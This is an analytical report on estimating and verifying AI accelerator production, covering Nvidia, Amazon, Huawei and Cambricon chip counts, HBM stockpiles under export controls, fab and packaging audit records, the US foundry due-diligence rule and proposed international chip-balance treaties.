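If the two sites did have 1.03 million chips, they held 74% of Amazon's total, whereas the midpoints of the assumed shares imply 58%. Those shares may have been too low, or the satellite-based count may have been too high, and Amazon's total isn't enough to tell which. The total is also slightly vague, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%.

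An earlier forecast, which Morgan Stanley based on CoWoS packaging allocations in February 2025, came closer. It predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI's revised series also has 1.1 million for 2025, after 300,000 in 2024. But the split between the years comes from SemiAnalysis, so Amazon's disclosure supports the forecast only indirectly.

Without a disclosure, estimates can be very uncertain. For Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia (an earlier line of inference chips), estimates of 2024 deployments range from about 200,000 to 1 million. Estimates for Google's TPUs are also uncertain. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about them in January 2026, its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36% because it included more of the advanced versions.

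### Sizes and causes of the errors

Some of the least accurate figures came from misreadings of reliable sources. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia had already sold more than 3.6 million Blackwells to four cloud companies that year. The slide behind that report showed orders, counted in dies. Nvidia had probably shipped about 650,000 packages to all customers by then, so the reported figure was more than five times the likely total.

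| Source and date | Estimate | Period | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, July 2023 | over 400,000 H100s a quarter | no date given | supply-chain research | exceeded in 2024 |
| Tom's Hardware, August 2023 | 550,000 H100s | 2023 | insiders | about 0.8–1 million |
| Tom's Hardware, 2023 | 1.5–2 million H100s | 2024 | insiders | about 2.4–3.1 million |
| Zuhair, 2023 | 300,000 H100s | Q2 2023 | shipping weight | probably fewer |
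| Forecast, late 2024 | 5 million Blackwell packages | 2025 | partly CoWoS plans | about 3.6 million |
| Morgan Stanley, February 2025 | 1.1 million Trainium2s | 2025 | CoWoS allocations | about 1.1 million |
| Manufacturing Dive, March 2025 | 3.6 million Blackwells sold | early 2025 | Nvidia's slide | 1.8 million packages ordered |
| Epoch AI | 4.3 million Hoppers | to October 2025 | revenue ÷ price | 4 million disclosed |
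| Epoch AI | 2.54 million Blackwells | to October 2025 | revenue ÷ price | 3 million disclosed |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 2.5 million Trainium2s | to end of 2025 | data-centre counts | 1.4 million disclosed |

Confusing dies with packages doubles or halves a Blackwell count. Counting a different range of products can change a total even more, as with TechInsights' figure of 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Both errors are easy to correct once someone finds the small print or the product list.

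Wrong prices usually cause smaller errors but are harder to detect. For example, one research firm put the price of Google's TPU v7 at $8,000, while Epoch AI uses $12,000. The same revenue would imply 50% more chips at the lower price.

Nvidia's revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, Nvidia later clarified that Huang's $500 billion forecast covered Blackwell and Rubin sales in 2025 and 2026 together and included networking. Dividing that total by 10 million packages gives $50,000 per package, which is too high to use as a chip price.

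Production delays lower the actual number relative to a forecast, while extra orders can raise it. Forecasts also start to look like measurements as people repeat them. The Financial Times published the figure of 550,000 H100s for 2023 in August, with more than four months of the year left, so it was a forecast, even though it looks like a sales figure.

### How independent are the estimates?

Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates partly to fit Nvidia's disclosure, and the adjustment may have been large. The H100 reportedly cost $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024, but Epoch AI's average for that year is $28,200. At $22,500 per chip, the $78 billion of Hopper revenue in fiscal 2025 would mean 3.5 million chips instead of 2.8 million. Epoch AI also fitted its Trainium2 estimate to Amazon's figure, so only the Blackwell comparison, with its 15% gap, is still a useful test.

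That gap also affects the estimate of 377,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2025, which Epoch AI calculated from its sales counts. Another 460,000 Blackwells would have needed up to 32,000 more wafers, raising the total to as many as 409,000. The four designers' share of CoWoS would rise from 87% to 92%, and their share of HBM from 90% to about 94%. Both shares are still possible, so the component model could not have shown that the sales count was too low.

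Epoch AI says its 2025 estimate of 377,000 wafers agrees with independent published estimates. KeyBanc's forecast implies a similar number, 370,000, but UBS's implies a much higher 485,000. For 2024, JP Morgan's estimates are close to Epoch AI's for both Nvidia and AMD (45,000 wafers for AMD, against Epoch AI's 49,000). But JP Morgan's estimate of 70,000 wafers for all of Broadcom's orders is 37% more than Epoch AI assigns to Google's TPUs.

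Estimates can agree closely because they share sources. SemiWiki, an industry site, supplied capacity figures for every year-end in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI also compares its estimates of AMD's share (8.6%) and Google's share (about 13%) with SemiWiki's estimates of 8% and 13%. If SemiWiki's figures for total capacity are wrong, both sets of shares could be wrong together. The banks may also rely on the same capacity figures or the same contacts at equipment makers.

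Shared sources make an average of several estimates less accurate than it appears. If n estimates each have a standard error σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging five independent estimates, each with an error of 15%, would reduce the error to 6.7%. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.8, an illustrative figure, the average would have an error of 13.7%, hardly better than a single estimate. Any two of these correlated estimates would typically differ by less than 10%, so they would seem to confirm one another even when all five were wrong.

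News reports can also make one source look like several. Tom's Hardware repeated the Financial Times's report that Nvidia was targeting 1.5 to 2 million H100s. Zuhair's article in Wccftech then repeated the target and used Omdia's count as evidence that Nvidia was on track to reach it, crediting Tom's Hardware for both figures. Neither website provides evidence beyond the Financial Times's insiders and Omdia's unexplained weight.

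## Estimating Huawei's and Cambricon's output under export controls

Nvidia and Amazon have published at least a few totals that analysts can check their estimates against, but Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators, doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. It has reason to keep this secret, because many Ascends contain parts that US export controls should have kept it from getting. TSMC's revenue and packaging capacity are also little help in estimating Ascend output, since Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, for its compute dies.

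Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Other estimates are as low as 200,000 for 2025 and as high as "a few million" for 2026. Most of the disagreement is about how many parts Huawei had in stock and which kinds of memory an Ascend can use.

### How many dies SMIC could supply

| Ascend model | Compute dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|
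| 910B | 1 | 64 GB of HBM in four stacks |
| 910C | 2, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks |
| 950PR | 2, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB, probably not HBM |
| 950DT | 2, about 400 mm² each | 96 or 144 GB of HBM in four stacks |

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, conservatively estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below will reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 77 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer.

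SMIC doesn't publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. In the Poisson model, that implies 0.26 defects per cm², about two and a half times the density TSMC showed for its 5 nm process in 2020. At that density, 18% of the 910C's dies would be free of defects. If 60% of the die area could tolerate defects, as assumed earlier for the H100, the usable share would be 50%.

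The next table shows how many 910Cs a year of 45,000 wafers a month would supply, using Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80%.

| Share of SMIC's wafers for Ascend | 910Cs at 18% die yield | 910Cs at 50% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 206,000 | 580,000 |
| 20% | 590,000 | 1.7 million |
| 100% | 2.9 million | 8.3 million |

Outsiders know neither the share nor the yield. Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascend received a fairly small share because phone processors, which are smaller and yield better, made more business sense. They added that SMIC could change this quickly, so an upper bound has to use the bottom row. (They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers have room for only about 1.5 million, so they probably meant per year.)

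The 950 has smaller dies, so about 137 fit on a wafer, and at the same defect density 35% of them would have no defects. One wafer would therefore supply dies for 24 packages, compared with 7 for the 910C. An analyst who used the 910C's die size for the 950 would underestimate its logic ceiling by more than two thirds.

### Dies and memory bought before the controls

Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that these were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, Huawei's entire output in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2.0 million dies and required about 2.5 million, allowing for packaging losses. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied both years, so a bound based only on SMIC's wafers could have been close to zero while Huawei made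 more than a million accelerators.

Huawei also used SMIC dies, but stockpiled parts were clearly important. TechInsights took apart a 910C and found TSMC dies with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a December letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025).

The memory stock was even larger. The United States announced new HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, out of 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

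Epoch AI's component model shows signs of the same purchases. In its estimates for the last quarter of 2024, the four big US designers did not account for 36% of HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion. The unexplained share fell to 15%, or $940 million, in the next quarter. If Samsung's 7 million stacks held 16 GB each and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the unexplained supply in the last quarter of 2024.

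If $940 million was the normal level of other demand and error, the excess in late 2024 was $1.7 billion, close to the value of Samsung's shipments. But a 10% error in Epoch AI's estimate of that quarter's HBM market would change the residual by $750 million, so the match may be partly luck. As an upper limit, the whole $2.65 billion residual would have bought 13.8 million stacks at $12 per gigabyte, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs, but it can't be used to determine when Huawei would use them.

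### How much of the stock was left for 2026

To estimate the remaining memory, Epoch AI subtracts what Huawei had already used:

1. The 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of this, or 166 million.
2. Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. With a packaging yield of 80%, they used 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

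Small changes in these assumptions have a large effect on the remainder.

| Assumption | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's full output for 2024 and 2025 came from this stock | 40,000 |
| Epoch AI's central case | 280,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 410,000 |
| Huawei received all 13 million stacks | 540,000 |
| Huawei received all the stacks and lost none in packaging | 865,000 |

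The first row may explain why Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that some remains in 2026. Little was left if the 13 million stacks include those that Huawei put into chips in early 2024, but Epoch AI's starting point is reasonable if Chinese companies bought all of them in late 2024. An upper bound has to use the last row, which is three times the central estimate.

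### Why estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department under secretary, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI compares this with estimates from Bernstein, Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis. The last column below counts one die per 910B and two per 910C.

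| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | at most 200,000 | – |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 600,000 in 910Cs |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |

SemiAnalysis's total is 15% above Bernstein's but would require 39% more dies and HBM, because more of its chips are 910Cs. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's chip mix because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail.

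The Commerce figure probably covers a narrower category of chips. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described it as the number that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". If that excludes chips with TSMC dies, it explains much of the gap. The figure is very unlikely to count only chips that also use Chinese memory, because China made very little HBM in 2025.

The two sides disagree even about how many dies SMIC itself would make. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, which would take 34% of a year's wafers at an 18% yield or 12% at a 50% yield. Making 200,000 910Cs would take only 7% of the wafers at an 18% yield. Kessler's figure could have been right for the number of chips SMIC would supply at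 its existing allocation, but it would still have been far too low as a ceiling on Huawei's output.

### From 300,000 to a few million in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM. Three months later, US officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China partly because they expected Huawei's capacity for 910Cs to reach "a few million", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's December letter. The officials' figure is compatible with SemiAnalysis's lower one if the officials were counting logic capacity and SemiAnalysis was counting chips with domestic memory.

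Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million is the sum of four estimates:

| Model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only the 240,000 chips in the third row are comparable with SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000. The 950PR accounts for the largest difference. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth. But the 750,000 figure is a reported plan, not a count of finished chips.

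The estimates of smuggled HBM are even weaker. Epoch AI looks at two Samsung parts distributors that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, attributes their unusually high revenue to smuggled memory, and divides it by $15 per gigabyte to estimate the volume. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed in 2025, though they said others might exist.

Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* gives a similar number, 1.6 million, but for dies, which at two per package would make 800,000 accelerators.

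These differences matter much more for China's total than for the world's. Epoch AI converts its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. An error of 500,000 Ascends would be a third of Huawei's output but only about 1% of Nvidia's.

### HBM is the scarcest input, but not for every chip

The latest reports suggest that HBM still limits output of Huawei's most capable chips. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30% of its chips meet specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Reuters' sources said that Chinese designers couldn't get enough memory to raise output, and that smuggled HBM could cost several times the normal price.

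CXMT's wafer production provides a separate check on the figure of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT allocated 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will allocate 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It allows five months from wafer start to finished accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers started from August 2025 through July 2026. If capacity grew steadily from zero at the start of 2025, that period yields about 106,000 wafers, whereas multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give 360,000.

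| Yield of CXMT's HBM | 950DTs with 96 GB each |
|---|---|
| 20% | 229,000 |
| 30% | 343,000 |
| 70% (SK Hynix's level) | 800,000 |

The table assumes 508 dies of 3 GB per wafer, as in the earlier stacking calculation. It also uses Epoch AI's assumptions that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is near the low end of the range for current yields. If the reported yield covers only single dies, not finished stacks, the true number would be lower.

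Even 240,000 chips may be too high for 2026. With a five-month lag, HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in November or December won't become accelerators until 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM but didn't name its source, which could be older Chinese memory, existing stock or smuggled parts. If none of the 240,000 chips appear in 2026, Epoch AI's total falls to 1.26 million.

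The HBM limit does not apply to the 950PR. Its 750,000 units need 96 million gigabytes of memory, which would take only a few per cent of CXMT's DRAM output in 2026, which Patel and colleagues expected to be 257,000 wafers a month.

SMIC also seems to have enough capacity. At the defect density used above, all 1.5 million Ascends would need about 134,000 logic wafers, or 21% of a year's supply if SMIC's capacity grew from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. However, the committee's December letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. Logic wafers may therefore be scarce for SMIC's other customers even if Huawei has enough.

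Packaging is harder to assess. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience. Epoch AI's model includes a packaging yield but no limit on packaging capacity.

HBM no longer sets an upper limit on total Ascend production. Giving SMIC's entire 2026 capacity to the 950 would allow about 12 million packages at the same yields, eight times Epoch AI's estimate. The product mix is also about to change again. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects its next chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. An estimate that assumes 96 GB per package for all of 2027 could therefore be based on the wrong chip.

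### Cambricon publishes its production

Cambricon is a much smaller designer that also relies on SMIC. It is listed in Shanghai, and its 2025 annual report gives units produced and units sold. Epoch AI derives the 2024 figures from the growth rates in the same report.

| Units, all products | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 25,042 | 127,673 |
| Sold | 38,943 | 117,436 |

These figures give the change in stock directly, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate it from a balance sheet. Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold in 2025. Over 2024 and 2025 together, it sold 3,664 more than it made, so it must have had at least that many in stock at the start of 2024.

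The totals still include Cambricon's small device chips. Epoch AI assumes their average price stayed at the 2024 level, which gives about 7,200 of them in 2025. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main accelerator.

An HBM bound is a weak check on these declarations. If other Chinese companies received the 20% of the stockpile that Epoch AI doesn't assign to Huawei, they had enough memory for about 416,000 Siyuan 590s, which use 80 GB each. Cambricon sold about 135,000 in 2024 and 2025. It could have made three times as many within that limit, though other designers drew on the same supply.

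Cambricon discloses much less between annual reports. At an October 2026 briefing, investors asked its chairman, Chen Tianshi, about rumours that it would ship a million chips in 2027. Chen gave no shipment data and said the company had never discussed such a number, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026).

Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, or about 162,000 accelerators at the 2025 average price of 58,760 yuan. Bloomberg had reported a target of 500,000 accelerators for the year, but the annual revenue target that investors mentioned at the briefing, 13.5 billion yuan, would equal only about 230,000 at that price. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that the latest quarter's sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

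Cambricon also has a stock of parts. Its inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion in September 2026, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Chen said this year's write-downs of 502 million yuan were mainly for raw materials the company had stockpiled earlier. The accounts don't show how much of the inventory is HBM, so bounding Cambricon's production over the next year has the same problem as bounding Huawei's.

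## Fab and packaging records as evidence of production

Cambricon's warehouse records would presumably show how much HBM it holds. Factories also track individual wafers and dies so that engineers can find the cause when one fails. An inspector with access to these records could count accelerators directly instead of inferring the number from capacity and prices. However, the count would be accurate only if the records were, and the companies being inspected write them.

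### What factories already record

Fabs move 300 mm wafers in sealed boxes of up to 25, and the wafers in a box usually form one lot. The software that runs the fab, called a manufacturing execution system, logs each step a lot goes through, the machine used and any wafers scrapped. Each wafer has its own number as well as its lot number.

Wafer test produces a wafer map, a grid with a result for every die. The map uses separate codes for dies that fail and dies good enough only for a cheaper version. It therefore gives the exact number of dies per wafer and the usable yield after harvesting, both of which outsiders have to estimate.

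Many chips also have an electronic identifier, which the tester writes into the die by blowing fuses. It often encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, and suitable equipment can still read it after packaging. Each HBM stack has a similar identifier, a register that holds the maker's code, the week of manufacture and a serial number.

During assembly, the packager can record which compute dies and HBM stacks go into each package. Final test adds a result for each package, and shipping documents give its destination.

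SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, publishes standards for much of this data:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SEMI T7 | the two-dimensional code on the back of a wafer |
| SEMI E90 | how machines report each wafer's location and processing |
| SEMI E142 | the format of wafer maps, and of similar maps for trays and substrates |
| SEMI T23 | tracing single devices through the supply chain |

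E142 is the most useful of these standards for an audit because it lets a packager link a die's position on the wafer to its later position on a substrate. However, companies adopt the standards voluntarily. A common format makes records easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate or give an inspector the right to see them.

### An audit of one lot

Suppose an auditor picks one lot of wafers for Nvidia's H200, which has one compute die and six HBM stacks. The numbers below are invented, but they use the earlier assumptions of 60 dies per wafer, 44 of them good.

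| Step | Count | Removed or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 25 | |
| Wafers tested | 24 | 1 scrapped during fabrication |
| Dies tested | 1,440 | |
| Dies tested good | 1,056 | 384 rejected |
| Dies delivered for packaging | 1,050 | 6 broken in dicing |
| Dies packaged | 980 | 70 in the die bank |
| Packages passed | 950 | 30 failed final test |
| Packages shipped | 900 | 50 in stock |

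Every die tested must have exactly one destination, so the shipped packages and the dies removed or held back after wafer test must add up to the number tested:

900 + 50 + 30 + 70 + 6 + 384 = 1,440

The quantities of other inputs must also match the package count. Making 980 packages uses 5,880 HBM stacks, at six per package, and 35 interposer wafers, at 28 packages per wafer.

Packagers may mix dies from several lots, so an auditor would follow the die identifiers instead of the lot number. The audit can't be finished quickly, because a lot takes about 22 weeks to get from wafer start to sale.

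A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has cheated:

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Packager received 1,000 dies | 50 dies are in transit | 50 dies went to an undeclared packaging line |
| Memory maker delivered 6,180 stacks | 300 stacks are in storage | memory for 50 undeclared packages |
| Packager used 37 interposer wafers | two wafers failed or went to trials | up to 56 undeclared packages |
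| Designer received 920 packages | 20 came from another lot | packager under-reported its output |

A single discrepancy could easily be a clerical error. If 50 dies and 300 stacks were both missing, the auditor would have more reason to worry, because those are the quantities needed to make 50 H200s.

The totals can agree even when the records are false. If the foundry recorded 100 good dies as rejects, the map would show 956 good dies and 484 bad ones, which still add up to 1,440. The yield would fall from 73% to 66%, and a yield model couldn't rule out either figure.

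To detect this, the auditor has to check the scrap. If someone has removed the 100 dies, the auditor will count only 384. If the foundry crushes its rejects, inspectors could weigh them instead. An H100-sized die at full wafer thickness weighs about 1.5 grams, so the scrap would be about 150 grams short. Neither check would detect other silicon substituted for the missing dies, but reading identifiers and retesting some of the dies might.

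### How many records to check

An auditor doesn't need to retest every reject. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the size of a random sample. For a single round of checks, it is:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N)

Here n is the number of items to examine, p is the desired chance of finding at least one false item, M is the number of false items and N is the total number of items. If 100 of the 484 rejects are actually good dies, testing 10 gives a 90% chance of finding one. If only five are good, the auditor has to test about 220.

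The same formula works for whole lots. Nvidia's estimated Blackwell output for 2025 would have needed about 274,000 logic wafers, or 11,000 full lots. If 1% of the lots had false records, those lots would contain enough dies for about 60,000 packages. Auditing 229 lots would give a 90% chance of detecting at least one of them, provided that the auditors recognise false records. Smaller violations are much harder to detect by sampling. If only ten lots had false records, enough for 5,500 packages, the same chance would require auditing about 2,500 lots.

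Inspectors also can't use sampling to find lots that the foundry never entered in its records, so they need some other way to find them.

### What separate companies' records add

A false record is harder to maintain when several companies have counted the same parts. The memory maker records how many stacks it shipped and to whom, and the packager records how many it received. The designer has its own order, payment and delivery records. To hide 50 packages, someone would have to change all of these records consistently or obtain the parts elsewhere.

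No single company has records of the whole production chain. A foundry that doesn't do the final packaging may not know what its dies become, and a customer could have another company combine them into a more powerful product. A foundry can also record the correct number of wafers but name the wrong customer. TSMC could have correctly counted every wafer used for Huawei's 2.9 million dies without knowing where the dies would end up.

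TSMC both fabricates and packages most of Nvidia's accelerators, so the foundry and packaging records come from the same company. The best outside check on the packaging count is therefore the memory makers' shipping records. An accelerator made entirely by Samsung, including its memory, would lack even that check. In China the foundry, the memory maker and the packager may be separate companies, but they all answer to one government. If that government wanted to hide production, agreement among their records would be weak evidence.

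### Baker's fab inspections

Inspectors can supplement the records with measurements of their own. Baker adapts methods from nuclear arms control to a hypothetical agreement in which countries declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. The plan is meant to show that such checks are possible, and Baker says explicitly that it isn't a policy suggestion. It considers three ways of making chips in secret:

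| Secret production | Ways to detect it |
|---|---|
| Declared machines make more than reported | instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, monitoring of everything that leaves the fab |
| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | inspections, comparison of the building with its declared layout, checks on purchases, monitoring of what enters and leaves |
| An undeclared fab | satellites and other national intelligence, suppliers' sales records, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites |

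An instrument on a lithography machine could count exposures. An H100-sized die nearly fills one exposure, so 25 wafers with 60 dies each need about 1,500 exposures for every layer printed this way, plus some at the wafer's edge. Fabs sometimes strip a layer and print it again, so a slightly higher count would be normal. A count far above what the declared lots need would suggest that the fab was processing unreported wafers.

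The number of sites to inspect is manageable. According to Baker, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The cost per site is less certain, because Baker's estimates assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of its machines. The cost could be much higher if they had to stop production.

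Baker's list covers fabs and their suppliers but doesn't single out packaging plants, which need the same attention when counting finished accelerators. The count could start with packages that pass final test and work back to the dies.

### The US foundry due-diligence rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, already collects some production data from foundries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, took effect in January 2025. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry or packager then needs a licence to export it, unless one of these conditions applies:

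- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has vetted it, or "authorized". Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other places, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to supply information for the foundry's reports.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
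- A packager on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An H100 has 80 billion. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. This doesn't require the customer's design file, which BIS notes some contracts may forbid foundries to analyse.

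Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. The first report covered February to April 2025 and was due by the end of May. Each report names the designer and its products, gives the quantity sold that quarter and includes a customer-vetting form, with questions such as whether the buyer seems to be overpaying.

These reports come close to the production figure that a chip balance needs, because a foundry's sales include chips that the designer later fails to sell, such as Nvidia's stranded H20s. But the reporting duty doesn't cover approved designers, and the original list of 33 includes Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and Google's parent company, Alphabet, so the quarterly reports leave out most of the world's accelerators. BIS can require approved companies to report if it has concerns about them, so extending the duty would be a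 smaller step than creating one.

The reports may cover even fewer chips in future, because foundries can stop reporting a designer's chips once BIS approves the designer. Authorized status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. From then on, designers keep the status for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS expected the extension alone to add 20 approved designers.

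BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rule in November. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that attestations from foundries and packagers no longer suffice if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips that appear to fall below the transistor limit.

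The change took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's summary of the new rule doesn't mention a change to the quarterly reports. It is also unclear how strictly BIS enforces the original rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a House member's call to enforce a Biden-era control on chipmakers' due diligence, which is apparently the original rule.

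### Trade secrets, hidden lines and older chips

Lot records contain information that chip companies guard. A wafer map shows the yield, and a series of them would show a competitor how fast a process was improving. Shipping records show how much each customer buys. A company might agree to publish totals for each product and let inspectors see sampled lots only inside the plant, but the inspectors would still learn those lots' yields.

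If the company can edit its records after learning which lots the inspectors have chosen, the sample is weak evidence. Baker mentions that the IAEA addresses this problem with "mailbox declarations", in which a plant's operator submits figures before knowing what inspectors will check. A fab could do the same for each lot at wafer test and again at final test. It would also have to keep the dies and packages on site long enough for inspectors to examine them.

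Undeclared production is a harder problem. Baker found no known case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. But those safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. The IAEA has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of those countries it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies.

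Secret chip factories are probably easier to rule out for now. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to be covert. A packaging line would be easier to hide, but it would still need good dies and usually HBM. If those came from declared plants, the loss should appear in the plants' records or scrap.

Much of the production record for existing chips may be incomplete. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so companies could start discarding those for the first H100s, which shipped in late 2022, in late 2027. The rules don't necessarily cover wafer maps or test logs, which a factory may delete sooner. A die's identifier would survive, but without the foundry's database it might show only where the die came from, not how many others the foundry made.

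## Using production bounds in an international chip balance

Inspectors could use fab and packaging records only if an agreement gave them access, as several proposed agreements would. The thresholds in these proposals show how accurate a production figure would need to be. The strictest proposal covers any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, but an estimate of world production based on wafers, memory and packaging can easily be wrong by a million accelerators.

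### What the proposals ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its rules would provide a source for every entry in a chip balance:

| Entry | Source under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Opening and closing stock | registers of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, updated at least every 90 days |
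| Production | monitoring of logic and HBM fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly |
| Imports and exports | 14 days' notice of each transfer, which needs approval |
| Retirements | certificates of supervised destruction |

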